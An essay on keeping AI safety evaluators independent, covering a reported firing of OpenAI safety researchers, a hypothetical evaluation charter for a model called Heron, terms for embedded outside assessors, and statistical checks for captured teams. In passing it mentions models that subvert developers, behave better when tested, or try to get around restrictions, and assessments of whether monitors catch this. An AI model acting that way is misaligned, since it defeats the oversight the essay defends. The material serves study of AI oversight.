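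Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. That is a strong rule, but she may have to use it after losing her job, and a court will probably rule long after the product has launched.

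### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, and Wang co-led the safety-case programme. Korbak studied whether people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. He was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

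OpenAI's research leaders accused the three of breaking rules on sensitive information and said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces, they also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They declined to go into detail because they generally keep employment matters private.

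The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

According to Korbak's account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when, and he got nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

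In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described the three cases separately. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing its rules for the investigation, and that Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor. Balesni had consulted his managers, removed sensitive details from what he shared and understood that senior people supported the work.

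Wang's case did not involve METR. An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press. They had also heard rumours about a shared board memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

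Balesni said he believed the company had dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared, the rules that applied then and how OpenAI treated other people who did similar things. A company can investigate thoroughly without showing its evidence to the person it is investigating, so OpenAI's statement and Korbak's complaint could both be true. The researchers could also have broken a real rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them because it found them troublesome. That last possibility is the hardest to check, because it depends on how OpenAI treated colleagues whom nobody has named.

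California's new law would not clearly have protected Korbak's contact with METR, because METR is a nonprofit and not one of the authorities people can contact with the law's protection. His warnings to managers at OpenAI are more likely to be protected, but he would still have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

A better procedure would have left less to dispute. If a company suspects a serious leak, it should be able to cut off an employee's access within minutes. It can then delay the decision on dismissal and keep paying the evaluator while it gives her the allegation in writing and hears her answer. A director who did not bring the complaint can then compare her treatment with earlier cases and approve or reject the dismissal. This would take perhaps two weeks, and it would not protect someone who had sold secrets.

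Evaluators also need written rules about outside contact, covering whom they may contact, what they may share and who can approve an exception the same day. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR, but it signed METR as one of four embedded assessors the following month, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Even so, an evaluator who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders may avoid a permitted conversation.

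### A charter for a team of 12

Suppose Heron's maker has a 12-person evaluation team with a lead, eight testers, two engineers and a translator. Two testers cover each of four risks, so one can help with a repair while the other judges it. The company could adopt this charter.

> **Charter of the evaluation team**
>
> 1. **Lead.** The board's safety committee appoints the lead for four years and sets her pay. It must approve her dismissal or transfer and any cut of more than 10% in the team's budget.
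> 2. **Staff.** The company may suspend anyone's access immediately. It may dismiss a team member only after giving written reasons, hearing a reply and obtaining a committee member's approval.
> 3. **Pay.** Nobody's rating or bonus depends on launches or sales.
> 4. **Plans.** The team files thresholds, time limits and plans for unclear results before testing. Later changes apply to the next model.
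> 5. **Time.** The team gets the release version for 15 working days. A later change adds at least five days for every test it affects.
> 6. **Findings.** Only the author may edit a finding. Managers may attach one reply within two working days. The author approves the summary.
> 7. **Dissent.** Anyone may attach a one-page dissent, which goes unaltered to the chief executive and the committee.
> 8. **Stop.** If a result reaches a threshold, or the lead can't rule out that it does, nobody outside the development team gets the model until the lead lifts the hold.
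> 9. **Override.** Only the chief executive may override a hold, in writing, with reasons, conditions and an expiry date. The committee has three working days to reject the override, and the hold continues during that time.
> 10. **Repairs.** Whoever judges a repair must not have worked on it and must use examples that the repairer has not seen.

Heron's public launch is due on a Friday. Ten days before, on a Tuesday, the evaluators rerun the 14 unfinished questions with twice the time. Heron gets ten right, which raises its score from 132 to 142 out of 200, or 71%, above the threshold. The lead tells the chief executive, the head of product and the committee that afternoon, and the hold begins.

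On Thursday, the head of product replies that the rerun is unfair because extra time can only raise the score. His objection is reasonable, but the team had filed its plan for unfinished questions before the first test. The plan allowed extra time because a real attacker would not stop at the time limit. His reply goes into the file, and the threshold stays at 70%.

Meanwhile, the developers strengthen the filter for dangerous laboratory questions, with help from one of the two biology testers. They finish on Sunday night. The filter doesn't change Heron itself, so the score remains 71%, and the company now has to show that the filter can stop people from getting dangerous information out of it. The other biology tester starts attacking the filter on Monday morning and has five working days. She can't finish before close of business on Friday, the day of the launch, so the public launch has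 to move.

The chief executive doesn't want to postpone everything. On Monday she writes an override that allows a limited release to 40 business customers, with the biology features switched off. The override expires after 30 days. The biology tester attaches a page of dissent. She has noticed that three of the 40 customers are university laboratories, whose staff would have the equipment and a reason to look for a way around the restriction.

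The committee reads the finding, the head of product's reply, the override and the dissent. It allows the release on Thursday, on condition that the three laboratories are removed from the list. The company releases Heron to 37 customers on Friday, while the biology tester is still attacking the filter.

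## Using outside assessors

Everyone who enforces the charter at Heron's maker works for the company or sits on its board. If the chief executive and the directors agree to bury a finding, an evaluator can resign, or become a whistleblower and hope the law protects her. An outside assessor works for a different employer and can publish what she found if the contract allows it.

### What an outsider adds

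Heron's maker may have tested the model honestly, but a hospital considering buying access can't tell that from a system card the company wrote itself. A report from someone who was free to criticise the company is more useful to the hospital, even when its findings are favourable.

Outside assessors also bring different assumptions. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and says these tests help keep it from merely confirming its own beliefs. An assessor who has worked with several developers might notice that Heron's time limit is half what the others allow, which Heron's own evaluators may have no way of knowing.

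Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it in-house. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to the model. In addition, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo, a research lab that tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to place its own evaluators inside developers. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, which supports the paper's argument.

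Embedded assessors could fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that employee-like access allows deeper and more flexible assessments under tighter security. An assessor who reads Heron's logs on a company laptop in a company office doesn't need to take copies away.

### How outsiders lose their independence

An outsider who needs the company's permission to work can become as cautious as any employee. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio reviews a chapter of the company's August risk report. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot at OpenAI and hopes to follow it with a more complete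 assessment in early 2027. Starting small is sensible when secrets are at stake, but each organisation writes its first report knowing that the company it is assessing controls access to the next project.

An assessor paid by the company it assesses has the same conflict of interest as a financial auditor. Transluce avoids some of this conflict by taking no money from OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. Somebody else then has to pay the salaries, and an assessor that relies on donations may struggle to hire enough people. The laboratory experiments with advisers also suggested that refusing a fee doesn't remove the bias that comes from taking a side.

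An assessor's hope of a job with the developer can matter more than the fee, because developers want to hire the people who can assess frontier models. The developer may even want to buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in its favour, but an assessor that has had such an offer knows how much it might gain by staying on good terms with the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on declaring conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which in other fields make inspectors wait before joining a company they have inspected.

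Friendship between assessors and staff is harder to write rules about. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team will learn far more that way than from formal requests. After a year of working alongside staff, though, its members may find it unpleasant to write that a friend ignored a warning. A company could replace a third of the team every few months, which would interrupt friendships without losing everything the team has learned.

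Control over publication can make all the other protections useless, so evaluators and developers spent much of 2026 arguing about it.

### Anthropic gives up its veto

METR's spring review of Anthropic's risk report was limited. METR saw non-public evidence and drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but evidently didn't.

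A company's veto can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a paragraph to avoid a fight over the whole document. If the company does use it, readers never learn about the reviews it blocks. If Heron's maker held a veto and five favourable reviews appeared, nobody outside could tell whether there had been five reviews or eight.

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Reuters reported in October that, during difficult negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had then become more open.

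On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material.

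Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR, in the third tier, has the most access. Someone reading a review of an Anthropic model should therefore find out the reviewer's tier, since a favourable report from the lowest tier is one the company approved for publication.

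### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In the table, "not stated" means that public accounts of the deal don't include that term.

| Assessor | Access | Scope | Payment | Veto | Redaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
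| METR at Anthropic, spring | Selected non-public evidence | One section of a risk report | Not stated | Yes, unused | No specific requests from Anthropic | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Close to that of internal risk teams | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not stated | No | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Not stated |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | No | Confidential information | At OpenAI's request |
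| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitors, and approved staff | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Not stated | No | Confidential information, including evidence | At OpenAI's request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None | Only for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | At OpenAI's request |
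| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access", without a definition | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not stated | No | Confidential information | At OpenAI's request |

The announcement disappointed people who remembered the promise of employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal chat and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

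The rules on conversations with staff could hide the kind of finding that never reaches a system card. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules exist because employees can be wrong, and some may hold grudges. But suppose Heron's evaluator tells an assessor informally that someone cut the unfinished questions from the summary. The assessor would have to find the old drafts or ask the company to confirm the story, and the company might then work out who had talked. After the dismissals in October, most people at OpenAI would worry about that.

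Delaying publication is easier to justify for security holes than for findings about a company's conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. If an assessor finds a phrase that gets past Heron's filter, publishing it at once would help attackers. If she finds that someone raised the threshold after seeing the score, attackers can't use that, and a delay only helps the company launch before the finding is public. A contract could allow a fixed number of days' delay for security holes and none for findings about conduct.

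OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats such powers as proof that the assessments aren't independent (the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI). A company will always need some say in who assesses its models, because it has to keep spies away from them. The assessor could reduce the risk of abuse by publishing how many people the company rejected and on which permitted grounds.

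The assessors did win some useful rights. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permission to describe the limits of the work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints directly to the committee.

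Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone worried about softened findings, this is the largest gap in their scope. Transluce will examine whether the company's alignment tests are any good, which is valuable, but a good test's results can still end up in a footnote. The follow-up planned for 2027 would come closer to filling this gap, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results inform its decisions to release models.

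### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo complained within three weeks of the announcement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

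Neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo is missing. But they can compare the access Meinke described with what Apollo agreed to assess. Apollo has six people and four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from part of one training run might settle the first claim for that run. They provide very little evidence about the third, which depends on what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for work.

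Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. That would be honest, and Apollo has secured the right to publish it. But other people could later describe the result in a way that is true but misleading, such as "Apollo examined our largest training run and found no subversion", much like "Heron scored below the threshold mark".

The quarrel also suggests that Apollo is willing to annoy OpenAI early on, when it has the most access to lose. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for slightly better access during his last week there. An assessor that has to bargain for each document will run short of time and patience, so the company should agree to the full list of documents before the work begins and explain any refusal in writing.

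### What METR concluded in October

On 20 October, METR published a review of the section on "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

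Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a discussion headed "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Both points matter to readers, but someone relaying them in a hurry could easily leave out the questions about methodology.

The doubt about detection is serious because a method that nearly always gives the same answer provides little information. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose a company's methods would rate 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones as low-risk (both percentages are invented). Then 935 models would get the low rating, and 80 of them, or 8.6%, would be dangerous. That is close to the original 10%, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the rating.

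METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold indefinitely. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model, even if the company does nothing wrong. A reader in December would need to check what has changed before applying a judgement about July's models to a new one.

METR also reported that examples withheld from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company may have had good security reasons to withhold them, but only someone who had seen both versions could point out the difference. As in the spring, METR supported the company's conclusion but criticised its argument. An evaluator inside Anthropic might have reached the same opinion but probably could not have published it.

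### Proposals for stronger independence

METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. These changes would improve individual assessments, but the company would still choose its assessor. Other proposals are meant to make assessments easier to compare, or to take that choice away from the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system. The highest is continuous verification, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers most when a report is favourable, because "no serious problems found" could come from an auditor who had six weeks with selected documents or one who had a year with access to everything. Transluce's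 pilot would presumably be near the bottom, and labelling it with its level would stop people from mistaking it for a more thorough audit.

GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. At a minimum, assessors would examine how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. If major releases came every six weeks, each quarterly report would have to cover two releases.

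Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's own safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or disprove. Apollo also warns that the exercise may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. Starting from claims gives the assessor a definite question, but the company may choose claims that are easy to defend. For example, an assessor would have to confirm the true claim that Heron scored below 70%. She should also have the right to say that this is the wrong claim, and to test "a novice can't get meaningful help from Heron" instead.

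#### Assignment and payment through a third party

On the model of the Gujarat experiment, AI developers could pay into a central fund, and an independent body could choose the assessors, set their fees and publish a list of developers that refuse them access. Anthropic already requires that its evaluators own no part of the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers.

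Random assignment would work less well here than in the Gujarat experiment, which covered hundreds of factories. With five developers and four assessors, each developer would soon meet the same assessor again and could easily cultivate good relations with all four. Moving assessors between competitors would also make companies more secretive. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's team partly because such evaluators may work for other companies too. If the developers appoint the people who run the fund, they can put pressure on those people instead of the assessors.

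These are reasons to adjust the scheme, but not to let the developer choose the assessor. The independent body could keep an assessor at one company for two years, to give her time to learn its systems, and then move her after a cooling-off period. It could fill its own board with people who have no stake in any developer. It would also need somebody to repeat part of the assessors' work, as the back-checkers did.

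#### Licensed and government testing

A government could go further and forbid the release of a powerful model until a licensed tester or a public agency has examined it. The company would then have a legal reason to cooperate with the tester, which no contract now provides. For example, Heron's maker would not get approval if it withheld the logs of the 14 unfinished questions.

A government tester's influence depends mostly on its power to refuse approval. Without that power, it is another adviser the company can ignore. Mowshowitz reports that the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised a draft federal bill, leaked from Anthropic in 2026, because it would override significant parts of state law while apparently making it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the proposal it was based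 on, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. Suppose examining one model costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. If only two or three firms can meet the conditions for a tester's licence, they gain power over every developer that needs an appointment, and may give the first slots to established companies they have long worked with. A government could reduce the harm by examining only models above a high level of ability and by paying for small developers' tests from the central fund. It can't eliminate the problem, because large companies will always find it easier to employ people who understand the rules.

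Public examiners face political pressure as well. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (Reuters, 2025) reported that American regulators had postponed, scaled back or cancelled some examinations. Most of the changes concerned secondary matters such as reputational risk, but three people in the industry said that supervisors were also limiting examinations on some critical issues by specifying at the outset what they would assess. An administration can tell examiners to look at less even though a bank can't dismiss them, so an AI company that prefers light scrutiny could lobby for it.

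### Few people and a great deal to read

All these schemes compete for the same small group of specialists. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience, and he expected METR's team to use most of its capacity just to keep up.

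A shortage of time can push outside assessors towards less reliable methods, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Because the investigators disclosed this, readers can give the results less weight.

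A small team can still learn a lot if it chooses its own sample. For example, Heron's maker might have 100,000 transcripts of the model at work, ten of which show Heron trying to get around a restriction. Six assessors who each read 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days would get through 24,000. If they pick these at random, they have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the company picks them, the chance could be zero. METR's terms at OpenAI let it sample transcripts and set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so that access is worth more than a larger set of documents selected by OpenAI. Random sampling is less useful for finding a single rare event, because if only one of the 100,000 transcripts were bad, the six assessors would have a 24% chance of finding it.

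Secrecy limits what assessors can do with their findings. A source told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. For example, a description of how Heron learned laboratory troubleshooting might be both the best evidence of danger and the information a competitor would most like to read. Sending the full text of the findings to a board committee, as Transluce will, at least gives it to people who can act. But the committee might itself have wanted the launch, so a public agency with a duty of confidentiality would be a useful second recipient.

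### Leaving the hard questions to someone else

Outside assessors can make the insiders less careful. Heron's evaluator may decide not to fight over the time limit because an outside expert will look at it next month. The expert, who has six weeks and a long list, may assume that the company's own biologists settled the time limit long ago.

Suppose that each of two evaluators, working alone and carefully, would notice a problem 80% of the time. If both stay careful and work independently, at least one will notice it 96% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and notices it only half the time, the chance falls to 75%, lower than for one careful evaluator. These numbers are invented. The effect could be strongest for awkward findings, because everybody would prefer somebody else to report them.

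Managers can use the outsider in the same way. A head of product who dislikes the recommendation for a slower laboratory study might suggest waiting for the outside review, knowing that it covers only training. The company should list each open question with the one person responsible for it and the date the answer is due. Heron's evaluator should sign her finding before she sees the assessor's draft, and the assessor should write down her view of the 14 unfinished questions before she reads the evaluator's. If they disagree, the chief executive should get both versions.

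## Checking whether a team has been captured

A captured team can still have a charter, an outside assessor and a file of signed findings, so a board member, auditor or regulator has to check what happened to the findings. At Heron's maker, they could take the last 12 launches and work through the steps in the table. They should fetch the records themselves rather than let the company pick them.

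| Step | Records needed | Can an outsider do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare drafts with final versions | Every dated draft, with comments and their authors | Only for documents that changed after publication |
| List thresholds changed after results | Test plans, their version history and the time of the first score | Partly, from published policies and system cards |
| Regrade evidence without seeing the verdict | Raw answers, transcripts and test settings | Only if the company supplies them |
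| Plant known defects | A sealed description of each defect and every later document | No |
| Read the override log | The log, all adverse findings and the launch dates | No |
| Ask staff about pressure | A full staff list and anonymous replies | Partly, by interviewing people who are willing to talk |
| Look for scores bunched under a threshold | All scores near a threshold, including those of unreleased models | Partly, from published scores |

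### Drafts, thresholds and overrides

For each launch, two readers compare the first and last versions of the finding and of its summary. Without knowing which version came first, they mark every difference that makes the danger look smaller or larger. Suppose they find that 31 changes made the documents from Heron's maker milder and nine made them more severe. (All numbers for Heron's maker here are invented.) That imbalance may be a sign of capture, or the first drafts may have been too alarming.

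The comments can help explain the pattern by showing who asked for each change. Suppose technical reviewers asked for ten of the changes that made findings milder and eight of those that made them more severe. They were probably correcting errors in both directions. Product managers asked for the other 22 changes, and 21 of those made findings milder. The checker should compare those 22 changes with the raw results.

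To check thresholds, she needs the date someone first saw a score on each test and the date someone last changed its threshold, time limit or questions. Any change after the first score goes on her list, whatever its direction or reason.

Outsiders can make a rougher list from public documents. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It was also rewriting that framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The rewrite belongs on the list because OpenAI was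 changing its rules when it already had a result, although it still announced that awkward result. A checker would have to apply both the old and new rules to Astra to see whether the new ones were more lenient.

Checking for capture is harder when a company never says what result would have changed its mind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publish, before testing, examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect.

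An empty override log could mean that nobody overrode a finding or that nobody recorded the overrides. The checker should start with a list of all adverse findings and find out what happened after each one. The company may have fixed the problem, delayed the launch or signed an override. If it did none of these and launched anyway, someone overrode the finding without taking responsibility for it. The checker should also look for overrides that expired while customers were still using the model.

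### Regrading evidence and planting defects

In a blind regrade, an outside specialist grades the raw answers, knowing the test settings but not the company's verdicts. If someone had softened 10% of the verdicts, a random sample of 20 would include at least one softened verdict about 88% of the time. Two specialists should grade each item separately, so the checker can see how often honest experts disagree. If the company's verdict is nearly always the milder one, ordinary differences of opinion are unlikely to explain the pattern, because they should make the company's verdict harsher in some cases and milder in others.

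*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes something similar for a shared pool of test results. An independent evaluator reruns 2% of submissions and flags any result that falls outside the range the submitter reported. The sample covers every organisation at least once per cycle and gives extra weight to scores close to triggering a veto. This weighting would also suit an AI company, because results near a threshold are the easiest to soften. But 2% is too small a sample for one company. If Heron's maker ran ten tests for each of 12 launches, the evaluator would rerun only two or three of the 120 tests.

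Planted defects can show whether correct findings reach the chief executive, which regrading can't. A director and an outside engineer could make copies of Heron with known faults, such as a filter that fails whenever someone asks for the answer as a table. They would seal a description of each fault and give the copies to the evaluators as part of a rehearsed launch. Suppose the evaluators find five of six faults and report all five, but the summary for the chief executive mentions only two. Then the evaluators are doing good work, but the company is dropping some of their findings before the summary reaches the chief executive.

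The faulty copies must stay on the test system, and the director must reveal the exercise before anyone makes a real decision based on it. Staff should know that these exercises happen, but not when. They must treat every fault as real until the director says otherwise, or the head of product could dismiss a real fault as probably a drill.

### Asking about pressure

Asking about events is more useful than asking about culture. An outsider could ask evaluators and translators whether anyone has asked them in the past year to change a finding they believed was right, how often, and what happened if they refused. A company can score well on knowledge of procedures and still have frightened staff, as Boeing's survey showed.

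She could also ask the developers whether they had requested such changes. They may answer more freely than the evaluators, because many will see the requests as a normal part of the job.

In a team of 12 with two biology testers, a report that "one of the biology testers felt pressure" would narrow the source to those two people. The outsider should therefore keep the individual replies and give the company only totals, combined over several years if necessary.

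### Scores just under a threshold

Suppose the checker collects every score from the past two years that came within three points of its threshold. She finds 16, of which 14 are just below the threshold, which counts as a pass, and two are just above. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely patterns. Of these, 120 have exactly 14 scores below the threshold, 16 have 15 below, and one has all 16 below. The chance of at least 14 passes would therefore be 137/65,536, or about 0.2%.

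So luck is a poor explanation, but there are several other innocent ones. Developers may have kept improving Heron's filter until it just passed and then stopped, as people usually do when they reach a target. Most models may also be well below the threshold, so even honest scores would be more common just below it than just above. If 65% of honest scores near the threshold fell below it, the chance of such a split would rise from 0.2% to about 4.5%. The 16 scores also may not be independent. If ten came from versions of one model, they would be much weaker evidence than ten separate results.

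The version history can show whether people changed the model or the test between a fail and a pass. A change to the model may be a real repair, but the checker should also count the attempts, because an unrepaired model can pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

She can then ask an outsider to repeat the tests with new questions of equal difficulty. Most scores should stay below the threshold if the repairs were real, but many would rise above it if someone had dropped the hardest questions or trained the model on the old ones. The back-checks in Gujarat worked similarly. New questions matter because improvements often don't carry over to a second test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 24 studies of AI self-improvement in which the gains measured during development held up only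 partly, or not at all, in a separate audit.

Scientists have found the same kind of bunching in their own journals. Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a 2012 analysis by Masicampo and Lalande that found an unexpected number of results just under 0.05. *P-values* (2016) treats such bunching as a sign that researchers keep adjusting their analysis until it gives a significant result. But journals also prefer significant results, so results just above 0.05 may be scarce partly because they went unpublished.

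An outsider who collects scores from system cards has the same problem. If a company holds back every model that scores above a threshold, the published scores will all be below it, even if everyone has been honest. The test works properly only if it includes the scores of unreleased models, which an outsider usually can't get without the company's help.

### False alarms and misses

| Sign of capture | False alarm | Miss |
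|---|---|---|
| Most edits make findings milder | First drafts overstated the danger | The evaluator softened her first draft |
| Thresholds changed after results | New evidence showed the old figure was wrong | The company set an unreachable threshold at the start |
| Outsiders grade the evidence more severely | They lack context, or prefer to be cautious | The evidence they received was incomplete |
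| Planted defects disappear | The defects were too minor for a summary | Staff recognised the exercise |
| Many overrides | Evaluators object to trivial faults | Executives "accept" risks and leave the log empty |
| Staff report pressure | Ordinary arguments felt like pressure | Frightened staff skip the question, and captured staff feel no pressure |
| Scores bunch under a threshold | Developers repaired models until they passed | Someone moved the scores far below the threshold |
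| No blocked launches | Developers fixed problems early | Evaluators block minor products and pass the important ones |
| Evaluators leave | Rivals offered more money | Unhappy evaluators stay for their shares |

The flag rates from the earlier worked example, 17% with honest reporting and 8.5% with softened reporting, give a rough idea of how much a lack of blocked launches should worry a board. If every flag blocked a launch, 12 launches in a row would go ahead about 11% of the time with honest reporting and 34% of the time with softened reporting. A director who initially put the chance of softening at 20% should raise it to about 45% after 12 launches with no blocks. This increase is a good reason to ask for the drafts, but not to replace the team.

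A large number of blocked launches can be falsely reassuring, because a company with careless developers will block a lot of models even if its evaluators miss half the problems. The checker should look at which launches the evaluators blocked and how much money was at stake. A team that has stopped ten experimental features but has never delayed a flagship model may be independent only when little money is at stake.

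The checker needs to know why evaluators leave as well as how many do. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in one week of February 2026, one researcher left Anthropic partly to write poetry and another left OpenAI citing ethical concerns. The checker can compare evaluators' departure rate with that of developers of similar seniority. Rival companies want to hire both, so if evaluators leave twice as often, outside offers probably don't explain the whole difference. A director's exit interviews may reveal the other reasons.

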